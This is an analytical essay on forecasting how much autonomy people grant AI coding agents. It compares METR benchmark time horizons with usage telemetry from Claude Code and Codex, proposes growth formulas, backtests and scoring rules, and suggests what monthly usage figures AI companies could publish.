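| Human time for the task | An hour | 4 hours 50 minutes, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 | How well the person knows the code |
| Agent run time | 4 minutes | About 42 minutes, the 99.9th percentile in Claude Code in February 2026 | Model speed and slow tools |
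| Time between human check-ins | 2 minutes at most | 94 minutes, the 99.9th percentile in Jellyfish Research's data | People who watch without typing |

The time between check-ins was shorter than the repair's run time because the developer answered two permission prompts. Auto-approve would have lengthened the time between check-ins to four minutes without making the job harder.

The time between check-ins is the closest measure of autonomy, and the time a human would take on the task is the closest measure of capability. Run time depends on autonomy, capability and the computer.

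### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic argues that its data indicate a significant deployment overhang, meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. As part of its case, it compares METR's figure of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5 with the longest turns in Claude Code, which last roughly 42 minutes. METR's figure is about seven times as long, but it measures how long tasks take humans, while the Claude Code figure measures how long the agent works.

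Anthropic acknowledges this in a footnote, explaining that the five hours measure difficulty while the 42 minutes are elapsed time, and that "We do not attempt to reason across these metrics". In the main text, however, Anthropic concludes that the two kinds of evidence together suggest that people give models less latitude than the models can handle. The footnote is right that the two figures measure different things, so that conclusion needs other support.

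METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. If an agent is three times as fast, 42 minutes of its work would take a person about two hours, which is still short of five hours. If it is seven times as fast, the same work would take a person about five hours. In the web-shop repair, the agent was 15 times as fast, and at that rate the figure would be more than ten hours. Time spent waiting for slow tests reduces the human equivalent, because the agent gets little done while it waits.

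The two figures also refer to different points in different distributions. The 42 minutes is the length of the longest turn in a thousand, whether or not the work succeeded. The five hours is the difficulty level at which the agent fails half of its attempts. A user who wants an agent to succeed four times in five should compare the 42 minutes with the 80% horizon, which could easily be under an hour. That user might already be giving the agent as much freedom as it can handle.

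Anthropic also cites as evidence the smooth growth in run time across model releases in the same series, although Latent Space saw a rebound with Opus 4.6. Even if better models weren't the only cause of this growth, that wouldn't establish an overhang, because a better product may give the agent new abilities. If the agent couldn't keep track of a 40-minute job until an update improved its memory, the earlier version had no unused capacity for such jobs.

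Capability was also growing fast enough that it could account for the whole increase. METR measured a time horizon of about two hours for Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and nearly five hours for Opus 4.5 in December, an increase by a factor of 2.4. The longest turns grew by a factor of 1.8 over roughly the same months. People may have delegated more only because the models got better, with no reduction in any overhang.

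Anthropic also points to its own staff, who intervened less as success on their hardest tasks rose. But better models need less help, so that would also happen if there had never been an overhang.

More convincing evidence comes from comparing people who have the same models. Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on capability, use would be similar wherever a given model is available, but it isn't. OpenAI's staff run more agents in parallel than its customers do, and they give agents nearly all the work they do with AI. Differences in the kind of work explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it.

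So there is probably an overhang for many people, particularly those who check each step of work that agents do reliably. Its size is unknown, but results from OpenAI and Epoch AI suggest that it is smaller than benchmark horizons imply, because agents fail at many ordinary jobs that are short enough to fall within those horizons.

To measure an agent's time horizon on real work, a company could first find, for one kind of work, the longest jobs that users leave to the agent without stepping in, judged by how long they would take a person. It could then run agents unattended on a random sample of jobs of that kind, including longer ones, to find the length at which they stop being reliable enough. Horizons derived from usage are in the right units, but they include the user's help and cover only the jobs that users chose.

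### Which measure moves first?

Benchmarks could serve as a leading indicator because capability usually has to come before trust. Users won't leave an agent alone with a day's work until it has managed an hour of work. A company may also need months to write rules and train its staff, while a benchmark requires only tasks and a few weeks of testing.

Early 2026 loosely fits this pattern. METR's estimate rose from about five hours for Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, while Anthropic's longest turns became slightly shorter. But METR's confidence intervals overlap, and Anthropic's series ended less than two weeks after Opus 4.6 came out, so this is only an illustration. A proper test needs long series that cover the same months, and none are public.

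Benchmark results can arrive late, too. METR needs at least one or two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation, and it doesn't evaluate every model. In mid-2026 its page listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models without an estimate. By then, users had been giving both models work for some time, and Anthropic and OpenAI could see the results in their logs.

A product change can also affect usage before benchmark results change. Auto mode removed most of Claude Code's permission prompts without a new model. That could have immediately doubled the time between check-ins, but it wouldn't have changed the results of METR's benchmark.

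Usage records also remain informative when a benchmark reaches its ceiling. For about six months, between METR's notice in May and the November update, the published suite couldn't reliably distinguish between models with time horizons above 16 hours. OpenAI could still measure how much longer its employees' work with agents had become and how much more of it ran in parallel. Its records showed that delegation was still growing, though not whether better models were the cause.

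People also use agents for tasks that nobody has tested. When Anthropic rated groups of API tool calls for autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10, routine checks on whether computer systems were working scored 8.0, and sending meeting reminders scored 7.6. Neither task is difficult, and a person could do one check in a minute. They score highly because the agent starts by itself and no one directs it. A benchmark that ranks tasks by how long they take a person would place them near the bottom, so even a perfect forecast of the time horizon would do little to help predict how fast this kind of autonomy spreads.

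The better leading indicator therefore depends on what limits autonomy. For jobs that agents still fail, such as OpenAI's complex inference code, a rise in benchmark scores on similar tasks would be the earlier signal. Changes in defaults, prices and the habits of heavy users should be more useful for jobs that agents already do well, because capability is no longer the limit there.

### Company staff as early adopters

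If heavy users show what others will do later, the staff of AI companies are the obvious group to watch. On 11 June 2026, Codex produced these shares of the text that OpenAI's users generated in Codex and ChatGPT combined:

| Users | Codex's share of output tokens | Share of active users who used Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI employees | 99.8% | Nearly all |
| Business and enterprise plans | 63.3% | 17.3% |
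| Personal plans | 16.5% | Under 1% |

At 63.3%, organisations were roughly where OpenAI had been in late 2025. A forecaster could conclude that they are about seven months behind and would reach OpenAI's June level by early 2027.

But output tokens exaggerate how many people have changed their habits, because an agent writes a lot of code and intermediate text for each request. A small group can therefore account for most of the total while everyone else still chats. In organisations, the average Codex user generated about ten times as much text in Codex as the average active user did in ChatGPT. On personal plans, the ratio was at least 20. Organisations were far behind OpenAI when measured by the share of active users.

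The similarity also hides large differences between jobs, since the average legal worker in these organisations used Codex far less than the average engineer. Inside OpenAI, the median legal employee generated 13 times as much text across both products in June 2026 as in November 2025, compared with more than 50 times for the median researcher. Both groups have the same unlimited access, so access alone doesn't determine how quickly use grows. A forecaster interested in law firms should probably use the figures for OpenAI's legal staff rather than those for its researchers.

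Johnston and colleagues call OpenAI "an unusually favorable environment" for agents. Employees know the models well, share tips and face no limits on use. Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 of computing power a day on coding agents. At that rate, 240 working days would come to about $5.5 million per person. An employee who doesn't pay can run five agents on the same problem and keep the best result, but a customer who has to justify the bill may never do so unless prices fall a great deal.

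Employees also have reasons to use agents that other people lack. Their company sells the product and needs them to find its faults. OpenAI has publicly committed to building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that it had reached an earlier goal, an automated research intern, by September 2026. Under that pressure, employees may use an agent even when doing the job themselves would be quicker. High use would then reflect the company's plans as well as the agent's usefulness.

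The lag may not stay constant either. According to the same post, use by OpenAI's researchers was growing faster than use by its other teams, so the gap between the leading users and the rest was still widening. Organisations that increase their use more slowly than OpenAI did will fall further behind each month, even if they eventually reach the same level.

Staff data are therefore better evidence of what is possible than of when it will spread. They can show which jobs people delegate once cost and permissions are no longer obstacles, and a use that fails among staff is unlikely to succeed elsewhere soon. Forecasting when a use will spread requires data from paying users. If Codex's share in organisations is still around 70% in the spring of 2027, the seven-month lag was a coincidence.

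## Turning usage series into a forecast

Anyone who wants to forecast agent autonomy from usage data has to choose a target first. It could be the length of the longest unattended runs, the share of work that agents do without check-ins, or the total volume of delegated work. These can move in different directions, as in this invented example of one product:

| Measure | Spring | Autumn |
| --- | --- | --- |
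| Weekly users | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Delegated work per week, in human hours | 10,000 | 36,000 |
| Share of that work done without check-ins | 30% | 25% |
| Longest turn in a thousand | 60 minutes | 45 minutes |

Unattended work tripled, from 3,000 hours a week to 9,000. But the longest turns got shorter, perhaps because a faster model came out. People also checked in on a larger share of the work, perhaps because many of them were new users.

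Something similar probably happened in early 2026, when Claude Code's user base doubled while its longest turns became slightly shorter. Volume can also grow while people watch each agent as closely as before. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Running twice as many agents would double that ratio even if people checked on each one just as often.

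What to forecast depends on the decision. A security team that wants to know how far a faulty agent could get before anyone noticed needs a forecast of the longest runs. A company deciding how many reviewers to hire needs to forecast the volume of work and the share that people will still check.

### A formula for growth

The total amount of work that agents do unattended, W, is a product of four factors:

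W = U × r × h × s.

U is the number of users, r is requests per user, h is the average human time per request, and s is the share of those human hours that agents complete unattended. The formula is exact only if s is a share of hours rather than requests. If an agent does nine six-minute jobs alone and one ten-hour job under supervision, it completes 90% of the requests unattended but only 8% of the hours.

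Multiplied factors add up in logarithms, so the growth rate of W is the sum of the four growth rates:

g(W) = g(U) + g(r) + g(h) + g(s).

Johnston and colleagues found that weekly Codex users increased more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026, a doubling time of just over two months. The table combines that figure with invented growth in the other three factors:

| Factor | Growth over five months | Natural logarithm |
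| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | 5 times | 1.61 |
| Requests per user | 1.5 times | 0.41 |
| Human hours per request | 1.3 times | 0.26 |
| Share unattended, from 20% to 25% | 1.25 times | 0.22 |
| All unattended work | 12.2 times | 2.50 |

New users account for 64% of the growth in total unattended work, while the rise in the unattended share accounts for only 9%. If that share had stayed at 20%, the total would still have grown almost tenfold. A forecaster who fitted one curve to the total would therefore mostly be measuring Codex's popularity rather than autonomy.

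Forecasting each factor separately is better because the factors have different limits. Fivefold growth every five months is about 48-fold a year. At that rate, a product that began with five million weekly users would have about 240 million after one year and over 11 billion, more than the world's population, after two. The unattended share, at 25%, can double only twice before it reaches 100%. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. If that is time at the keyboard, it can roughly double before it fills a working week. Further growth per person would then have to come from bigger jobs or more agents running at once.

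Outsiders can't fill in the formula for any major product yet. OpenAI has published growth in users and in long requests, but not the number of requests per user or the share of work that runs unattended.

### From a series to a forecast

Before fitting a trend, a forecaster should write down exactly what the series measures, including which sessions count and when timing stops. The forecaster should then adjust for changes in who is using the product, because a surge of newcomers can lower the average even if nobody changes their habits. One way is to forecast the measure separately for new and established users, then combine the results using a forecast of sign-ups.

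Product changes need marking too. In their chart of Codex's growth, Johnston and colleagues mark the launch of the macOS app, which came with access for people on the Free and Go plans, as well as the Windows launch and a later update for knowledge work. A simple way to allow for a change like this is to fit

ln y = a + bt + cD,

where y is the usage measure, t is time in months, and D is 0 before the change and 1 after it. The coefficient b is then the underlying trend and c is the one-off jump.

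Leaving out the jump can badly distort the trend. Suppose a measure grows by 5% a month for a year and also jumps by 50% halfway through. A line fitted without a term for the jump rises by about 10.5% a month. It predicts that the measure will more than triple over the following year, although the underlying trend would raise it by only 80%. If the jump came in the latest month, no regression can distinguish it from the start of faster growth, so the forecaster has to assign a probability to each explanation. If a change alters what the numbers mean, as Claude Code's new default did for approval rates in August 2026, the forecaster has to start a new series.

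The forecast also needs a range. For a straight line fitted to n points, the standard error of a forecast at time x is

σ × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²),

where σ is the typical scatter around the line and x̄ is the average date in the data. Take six monthly values with a scatter of about 10%. The 95% range one month ahead extends a factor of about 1.5 either side of the central forecast. A year ahead the factor is 2.7, so a central forecast of 100 minutes comes with a range of roughly 35 to 275. Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that the trend continues and that each month's error is independent of the last.

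Shares need a different curve because they can't exceed 100%. Forecasters usually fit a straight line to the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives an S-shaped curve in the share p. OpenAI's legal and recruiting employees provide a good test. In January 2026, they produced almost none of their output tokens in Codex. The share reached about 20% by early April and about 75% a month later.

A straight line through January and April would have predicted about 27% for early May. An S-curve starting from 1% in January would have predicted about 42%, closer but still far too low. Johnston and colleagues note that the period coincided with a company-wide push to adopt Codex, including training sessions. Someone who knew about the push could have allowed for it, but it did not show in the earlier data.

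### Adding benchmarks and computing power

Benchmark trends can enter the forecast through the unattended share. It helps to write

s = f × g,

where f is the share of delegated work that agents can do reliably enough to be left alone, and g is the fraction of that work that people do leave alone. If f is 40% and g is 50%, agents do 20% of the work unattended. A better model that raises f to 60% would increase this to 30%. A change of habits that raised g to 80% would increase it to 32% with no new model. This is a simplification, because people also leave agents alone with work that they do badly.

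Benchmarks help estimate f, and usage data help estimate the product of f and g, but a benchmark has to match the kind of work being forecast. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, estimates that time horizons are around 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify as on METR's tasks. It estimates that horizons on typical internal tasks at AI companies are a half to a third as long as on METR's. Together, these estimates imply that the horizon differs by a factor of 40 to 60 between the two kinds of work. Naam's estimate of the gap between METR's tasks and internal tasks was more than ten times as large, partly because it used an 80% success rate.

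METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives one way to turn capability into a share of tasks. The model takes computing power and human labour as inputs and uses no deployment data. It multiplies computing power by software efficiency to get "effective compute". The share of research tasks that AI can automate follows an S-curve as effective compute grows, reaching half at a certain level. The same shape could describe f, with usage data added to estimate g.

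Computing power also limits the total volume of delegated work. Suppose a trend implies that this volume will grow 30-fold in a year, but the computing power available for agents grows only fivefold. Each hour of delegated work would then have to use a sixth of the computing power it uses now. If that seems unlikely, the forecast is too high.

### A six-week backtest

A backtest applies a forecasting method to past data and compares the result with what happened. Anthropic's figures for the longest turns in Claude Code allow a small one. Extending the autumn's four-month doubling time from the January peak to mid-February, about 1.4 months later, would have given a forecast of

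45 × 2^(1.4/4) ≈ 57 minutes.

Anthropic reported about 42 minutes. Two simpler methods did better:

| Method, starting from 45 minutes | Forecast | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubling every four months | 57 minutes | 36% too high |
| Adding six minutes a month | 53 minutes | 27% too high |
| No change | 45 minutes | 7% too high |

The choice between an exponential curve and a straight line mattered less than the assumption that growth would continue at all.

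The test is unfavorable to the trend because it starts from the highest value Anthropic reported. A growth rate measured from a low point to a peak usually overstates growth in the weeks that follow. The 42-minute figure also has no exact date. If it describes late January, three weeks after the peak, the forecast would have been about 51 minutes and the error would have been smaller.

New users and the end of the holidays may have lowered the percentile, so the miss also does not show that people stopped giving agents more freedom.

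How bad the miss was depends on how wide the forecast's range was. With a standard deviation of 10%, a result of 42 minutes or less would have had about a one-in-a-thousand chance, and the forecaster should have rethought the method. With a standard deviation of 25%, the chance would have been about one in nine, which is unremarkable. The backtest is therefore good evidence against a narrow forecast based on the four-month doubling time, but weak evidence against long-run growth.

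A better backtest would fix the method in advance and apply it from many starting dates, but Anthropic's chart covers only about 20 weeks. Fitting the trend to the first eight weeks would leave twelve, enough for only two six-week forecasts that don't overlap.

### Testing whether usage leads

A more important question is whether usage data improve forecasts that already use benchmarks. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) observes that rising time horizons correlate "neatly" with the rapid growth in coding agents. But almost any two growing series correlate, so the correlation doesn't show that either one helps predict the other.

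A proper test needs a target that isn't itself the proposed leading indicator. For example, a company could try to predict y, the log-odds of the share of ordinary users' work that runs without check-ins, six months ahead. It would compare two models:

y(t+6) = α + βy(t) + γb(t)

y(t+6) = α + βy(t) + γb(t) + δu(t−1)

Here b is the logarithm of the best published time horizon, and u is the logarithm of the longest runs among the heaviest users, lagged by a month because usage data take time to collect. Both models include the latest value of y. Without it, the usage data could seem to improve the forecast just because they reflect the current level of y.

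The company fits both models to the data up to a given month, forecasts six months ahead, records the errors, then moves forward a month and repeats. Usage has leading power if the second model's average squared error is reliably smaller. Each forecast has to use only the figures available at the time. METR corrected a mistake in March 2026 that had affected its measurements, so using the corrected values for February would give the models information that nobody had then.

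Published data are far too sparse for this. METR's page lists new measurements on 15 dates between March 2025 and May 2026, with gaps of one day to ten weeks. Anthropic's text gives three values for the longest turns, too few even to estimate the second model's four coefficients.

Monthly data would help, but the evidence would accumulate slowly. Two years of data, with the first year used to fit the models, allow two six-month forecasts that don't overlap. If usage data were useless and each comparison were a coin toss, the second model would still have a 25% chance of forecasting better both times. Forecasting better five times out of five would be much stronger evidence, since the chance of that happening by luck is about 3%, but it would require three and a half years of data.

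Comparing many groups is faster. OpenAI could check whether the departments where heavy users' run times rose most in April were also the ones where other users' run times rose most by July. Comparing a thousand customer companies would be better, but they wouldn't be a thousand independent tests, because a new model reaches all of them at once.

### Questions that can be scored

A forecast can only build a track record if someone can score it. Import AI reports that Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, thought it wasn't unreasonable to expect AI to do tasks of about 100 hours by the end of 2026. No result could prove that wrong, because it gives no probability. Cotra's January forecast is much more useful because it gave a 20% chance of more than 40 hours.

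The Brier score is a simple rule for yes-or-no questions. If a forecaster gives a probability p, the penalty is

(p − o)²,

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The rule is "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by giving their real belief. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70%, but 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

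For a quantity such as run length, forecasters can give a full probability distribution. The continuous ranked probability score evaluates that distribution by adding up the Brier penalties over every threshold. If the score is computed on the logarithm of run length, an error by a factor of two counts the same at 20 minutes as at two hours.

Here are two sample questions:

| | Longest runs | Work per engineer |
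| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Will the 99.9th percentile of turn length in interactive Claude Code sessions exceed 120 minutes in June 2027? | Will at least 15% of contributor-days in OpenAI's public Codex repository contain 24 or more hours of estimated human work in the second quarter of 2027? |
| Source | A seven-day average that Anthropic publishes by 31 December 2027; the latest date in June counts | A repeat of Epoch AI's analysis by 30 September 2027, with the same three models, instructions and rule for choosing contributors |
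| Latest known value | About 42 minutes, February 2026 | 8.2%, second quarter of 2026 (partial) |
| Void if | Anthropic publishes no figure or changes its definition of a turn | The repository closes or any of the models is no longer available |

For the first question, a four-month doubling time would raise the figure from 42 minutes in February 2026 to about 11 hours by June 2027. The answer is yes if the doubling time over that period averages less than about ten and a half months. Even fairly slow growth would therefore pass the 120-minute threshold, but very slow growth would not.

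The first question also depends on Anthropic publishing the number. If the company is more likely to publish impressive figures, the questions that resolve will lean towards yes. A companion question could cover whether it publishes the number at all. The second question, which uses a public repository, avoids this problem because anyone can analyse the data, but it measures the amount of work per person and can't show how much of that work ran unattended.

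### Forecasts that use evidence from inside AI companies

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecast dates much earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The biggest influence on the forecast was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate.

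Lifland and colleagues compare several methods, including these:

| Evidence they extrapolate | Predicted arrival |
| --- | --- |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| AI's skill at choosing research directions | July to September 2027 |
| Their earlier model, keeping only the runs that match METR's assessment | February 2027 (median) |

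The automation levels are the closest of these to deployment telemetry. They come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how people oversee agents and where computing power goes. Campbell (2026) reports the 26 percent figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

A forecaster extrapolating a share like this has to decide what level counts as complete. On an S-curve that took a year to go from 26% to 95%, reaching 99% would take another five months. The last few per cent may also be the hardest work, in which case progress would fall behind the curve.

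The group's August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), used deployment evidence differently. It predicted the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group had previously relied on METR's time horizon, but nobody knows which horizon corresponds to that milestone, so they added company revenue and coding uplift (how much AI speeds up engineers).

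Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder around May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the date would be November 2027.

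The doubling time is the weakest input. It is based partly on surveys of Anthropic employees, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. But the first figure is a median for people selected for heavy use of Claude Code, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Some of the apparent growth could come from changes in who answered and how the answers were averaged. Kokotajlo's estimate of five months is longer, and so more cautious, than the surveys imply.

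Revenue reflects both how much people use AI and how much they will pay for it. The AI Futures Project found that the leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index. The project acknowledges that revenue also depends on profit margins and how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers. A price cut could therefore look like slower growth in capability.

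All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. I would be cautious about that if the same people chose all the inputs, and the group itself says it may have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views. Less than three months later, new evidence moved the forecasts well outside what the agreement between the methods had suggested.

Even the most aggressive version of the August forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November, the speed-up Lifland and colleagues now infer. If they are right, the forecast's Brier penalty is at least 0.92 out of a maximum of 1. But METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, so the true speed-up may have been below 1.7 times. Lifland and colleagues usually grade *AI 2027* without using probabilities.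 In August they estimated that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, which helps to adjust dates but can't show whether a forecaster was overconfident.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra and the AI Futures Project both rely heavily on the same METR assessment, so this argument is not independent support for the project's dates. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, considers the existing evidence insufficient for forecasting how automated AI research will develop.

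### Do organisations set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They see a growing gap between tasks with easily verified results and open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

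Narayanan objects to reading Anthropic's automation chart as a forecast of an intelligence explosion. He argues that delegating a task is different from automating it, and that automating every task is different from automating the whole process. He expects people to remain a bottleneck because they do the work between the tasks, which is hard to specify but essential. His precedent is software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies but products ship only moderately faster.

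The AI Futures Project makes the opposite assumption in its August model, where the curve for coding automation has a ceiling above 100%, so AI eventually does every coding task. The group considers it unrealistic that some important coding tasks would always remain for people. Much of the disagreement is about whether any such tasks will remain. If none remain, a company can take people out of the process, and their speed no longer limits progress. If even 5% of the work still needs a person and that part takes as long as before, speeding up the other 95% can make the whole process at most 20 times as fast.

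Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives some support to the view that some work still needs people. It reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its ability to choose goals. It doesn't establish how long those gaps will last.

The two sides are also partly forecasting different things. The AI Futures Project forecasts what the leading AI company could build if development went as fast as technically possible. Kapoor and colleagues focus on effects across society. A superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 while most law firms still required a person to approve every document.

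OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff provide evidence for both sides of the narrower question of how much work people leave to agents. They had access to the same tools as the engineers but started using Codex much later, which fits the view that organisations set the pace. But they caught up quickly once the company made a serious effort. Organisational change can evidently be fast where employees know the technology well and management wants the change.

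Data from ordinary companies could help show which limit matters more. If the unattended share rises soon after each new model at companies that changed nothing else, capability is probably the main limit. If it rises mostly at companies that have retrained staff or rewritten their approval rules, a forecaster should spend less time on benchmark trends and more on finding out how many other companies plan to make these changes.

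## What AI companies could publish

To find out whether capability or organisational change determines how fast autonomy grows, a forecaster would need regular figures on how ordinary customers use agents. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish a good deal of usage data, but much of it irregularly. The measures closest to autonomy, such as run times and permission settings, have mostly appeared only once or twice.

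### What is public now

Anthropic's Economic Index is the longest series. From January 2025 to February 2026, it used seven-day samples taken two to five months apart. Anthropic now samples continuously and can follow usage by the hour, but the main text of the June 2026 edition has no run times or approval rates. Those figures come from occasional studies, mainly one from February 2026 that Anthropic said it planned to extend.

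OpenAI's most detailed figures on run time are in the Codex study by Johnston and colleagues. The company also has a recurring publication about its business customers, *Enterprise signals*. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) introduced the latest edition on 12 August, along with a working paper on how organisations adopt ChatGPT.

| Source | Frequency | Main measures | Data for outsiders | Main gaps |
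| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economic Index | Irregular | Tasks, outputs, success, autonomy rated from 1 to 5 | Dataset, with monthly totals since June 2026 | Run times and permission modes; chat and Cowork combined |
| Anthropic's autonomy study | Once, February 2026 | Turn length, auto-approve, interruptions | Charts and an appendix | Later values on the same definitions |
| Codex study | Once, with data to June 2026 | Daily run time, parallel agents, estimated human time | Figures in the paper | Requests per user; share of work done unattended |
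| *Enterprise signals* | Recurring | Output tokens per active user, Codex's share of tokens, use of plugins | Figures on a web page | Run times, approvals and success |

OpenAI also has a page where anyone can browse data on individual ChatGPT use by country and purpose. One-off studies, each covering a single period, have used other companies' data. Google researchers analysed Gemini conversations about images, and another study used Cursor's data to measure how the complexity of requests changed at 500 companies.

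*Enterprise signals* relies heavily on output tokens, which OpenAI calls a useful proxy for the depth of AI use. Output tokens probably carry some information about autonomy too. Anthropic found a correlation of 0.68 between the average autonomy rating and the median number of tokens across types of output in chat and Cowork. But that correlation compares different types of output, such as apps, translations and recipes, so it doesn't show that a customer whose token use doubles has started supervising less.

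The headline comparison in *Enterprise signals* also has a problem that a small change would fix. Each month, OpenAI ranks its enterprise customers by output tokens per active user. It then compares the top 10%, which it calls "frontier firms", with typical firms, which are those between the 45th and 55th percentiles. Frontier firms generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user as typical firms in January and 8.3 times as many in June. OpenAI describes this as the leading firms pulling away.

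OpenAI ranks the firms again each month, so the leaders in June may not be the firms that led in January. Suppose firm A leads in January with 26 units per user, while the typical firm has 10. By June, firm B has risen from 10 to 83, while firm A and the typical firm haven't changed. The ratio between the leading firm and the typical firm has grown from 2.6 to 8.3, even though firm A had no growth. Tracking January's top 10% of firms through June would show whether the same firms pulled further ahead.

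Growth multiples are also hard to use without starting values. OpenAI reports that weekly Codex users in legal jobs at its enterprise customers grew 108-fold after February, compared with fivefold in engineering. If there had been 50 legal users and 20,000 engineering users in February, there would now be 5,400 legal users and 100,000 engineering users, and engineering would have gained about 15 times as many users as legal work.

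### A minimum monthly release

Seven items would remove most of the ambiguities that make the current figures hard to forecast from.

| Monthly item | Error it prevents |
| --- | --- |
| Run-time percentiles, with the number of turns and accounts | Reading noise or a few enthusiasts as a trend |
| The same percentiles for a fixed group of users | Reading an influx of beginners as a loss of trust |
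| Permission mode by session, and who chose it | Reading a new default as a change in habits |
| Distribution of estimated human time per request | Reading heavier use as bigger jobs |
| Success by task length | Reading ambitious requests as finished work |
| Internal use on separate rows | Reading staff habits as customer habits |
| Log of product and classifier changes | Reading a new method as a new trend |

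Readers can use the number of turns to estimate how precise a percentile is. In a random sample of n turns, about n/1,000 exceed the 99.9th percentile, and that count varies by roughly twice its square root. The count is 1,000, give or take about 6%, for a million turns, and 40, give or take about 31%, for 40,000 turns. If the share of turns longer than a given length falls to a quarter whenever that length doubles, the error in the percentile itself is about half as large, or 3% for the larger sample and 15% for the smaller. The real error is bigger when many of the long turns come from the same people, so the release should also give the number of accounts behind those turns.

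Success rates by task length matter because people may ask agents for more than they can deliver. If requests for tasks that would take a person at least eight hours rose from 2% to 4% of all requests while their success rate fell from 50% to 25%, the share of requests that were both long and successful would stay at 1%. Without the success rates, the rise in long requests would look like a doubling of delegated work.

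A company's own staff can account for many of the longest turns even if they are a tiny part of the user base. Suppose staff produce 1% of turns and 5% of those last over 45 minutes, while only 0.05% of customers' turns do. Staff then account for about half of the turns over 45 minutes. Removing staff from the totals would be enough for a forecast of customers' use, but reporting staff in a separate row would also let forecasters test whether customers' use follows staff use after a stable delay.

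The change log should list new defaults, models, usage limits and classifiers, with their dates. Whenever a classifier changes, the company should run the old and new versions on the same month's data. If the old version puts 20% of sessions in a category and the new one puts 24% there, outsiders can tell that four percentage points of the reported increase come from the change in classifier.

Here is one row of such a release, with invented values. Other rows would cover scheduled runs, newer users and the company's own employees.

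| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Month and product | March 2027, coding agent, interactive sessions |
| Group | Customers who joined in the second half of 2026 |
| Accounts active this month | 412,000 of an original 509,000 |
| Turns | 61.3 million |
| Turn length: median, 99th and 99.9th percentiles | 48 seconds, 14 minutes, 52 minutes |
| Accounts behind the longest 0.1% of turns | 23,400 |
| Starting mode: manual, automatic review, no checks | 11%, 71%, 18% |
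| Sessions where an employer set the mode | 9% |
| Requests by human time: under 1 hour, 1 to 8 hours, over 8 hours | 87.1%, 12.0%, 0.9% |
| Success in the same three bands | 71%, 58%, 41% |
| Versions | Turn definition 2, time estimator 4, success classifier 3 |

The longest 0.1% of turns were 61,300 turns spread over 23,400 accounts, or about 2.6 each, so long runs aren't confined to a few enthusiasts, though those accounts are under 6% of the group. Users averaged about 149 turns a month. With that figure, a forecaster can tell next month whether a rise in long requests comes from longer jobs or just from more requests. About a fifth of the original accounts weren't active, so the remaining users may be unusually satisfied.

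Much of the necessary infrastructure already exists. Anthropic samples its traffic every day, and OpenAI offers enterprise customers a customised benchmark that compares them with other firms. The largest new task is probably validating the time and success estimates, since a monthly series of badly calibrated estimates wouldn't help much.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

Companies could instead let outsiders examine the data and report what they find. METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is a good test of this, although it was about the speed of AI progress and only partly about usage.

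Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the terms under which METR worked at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

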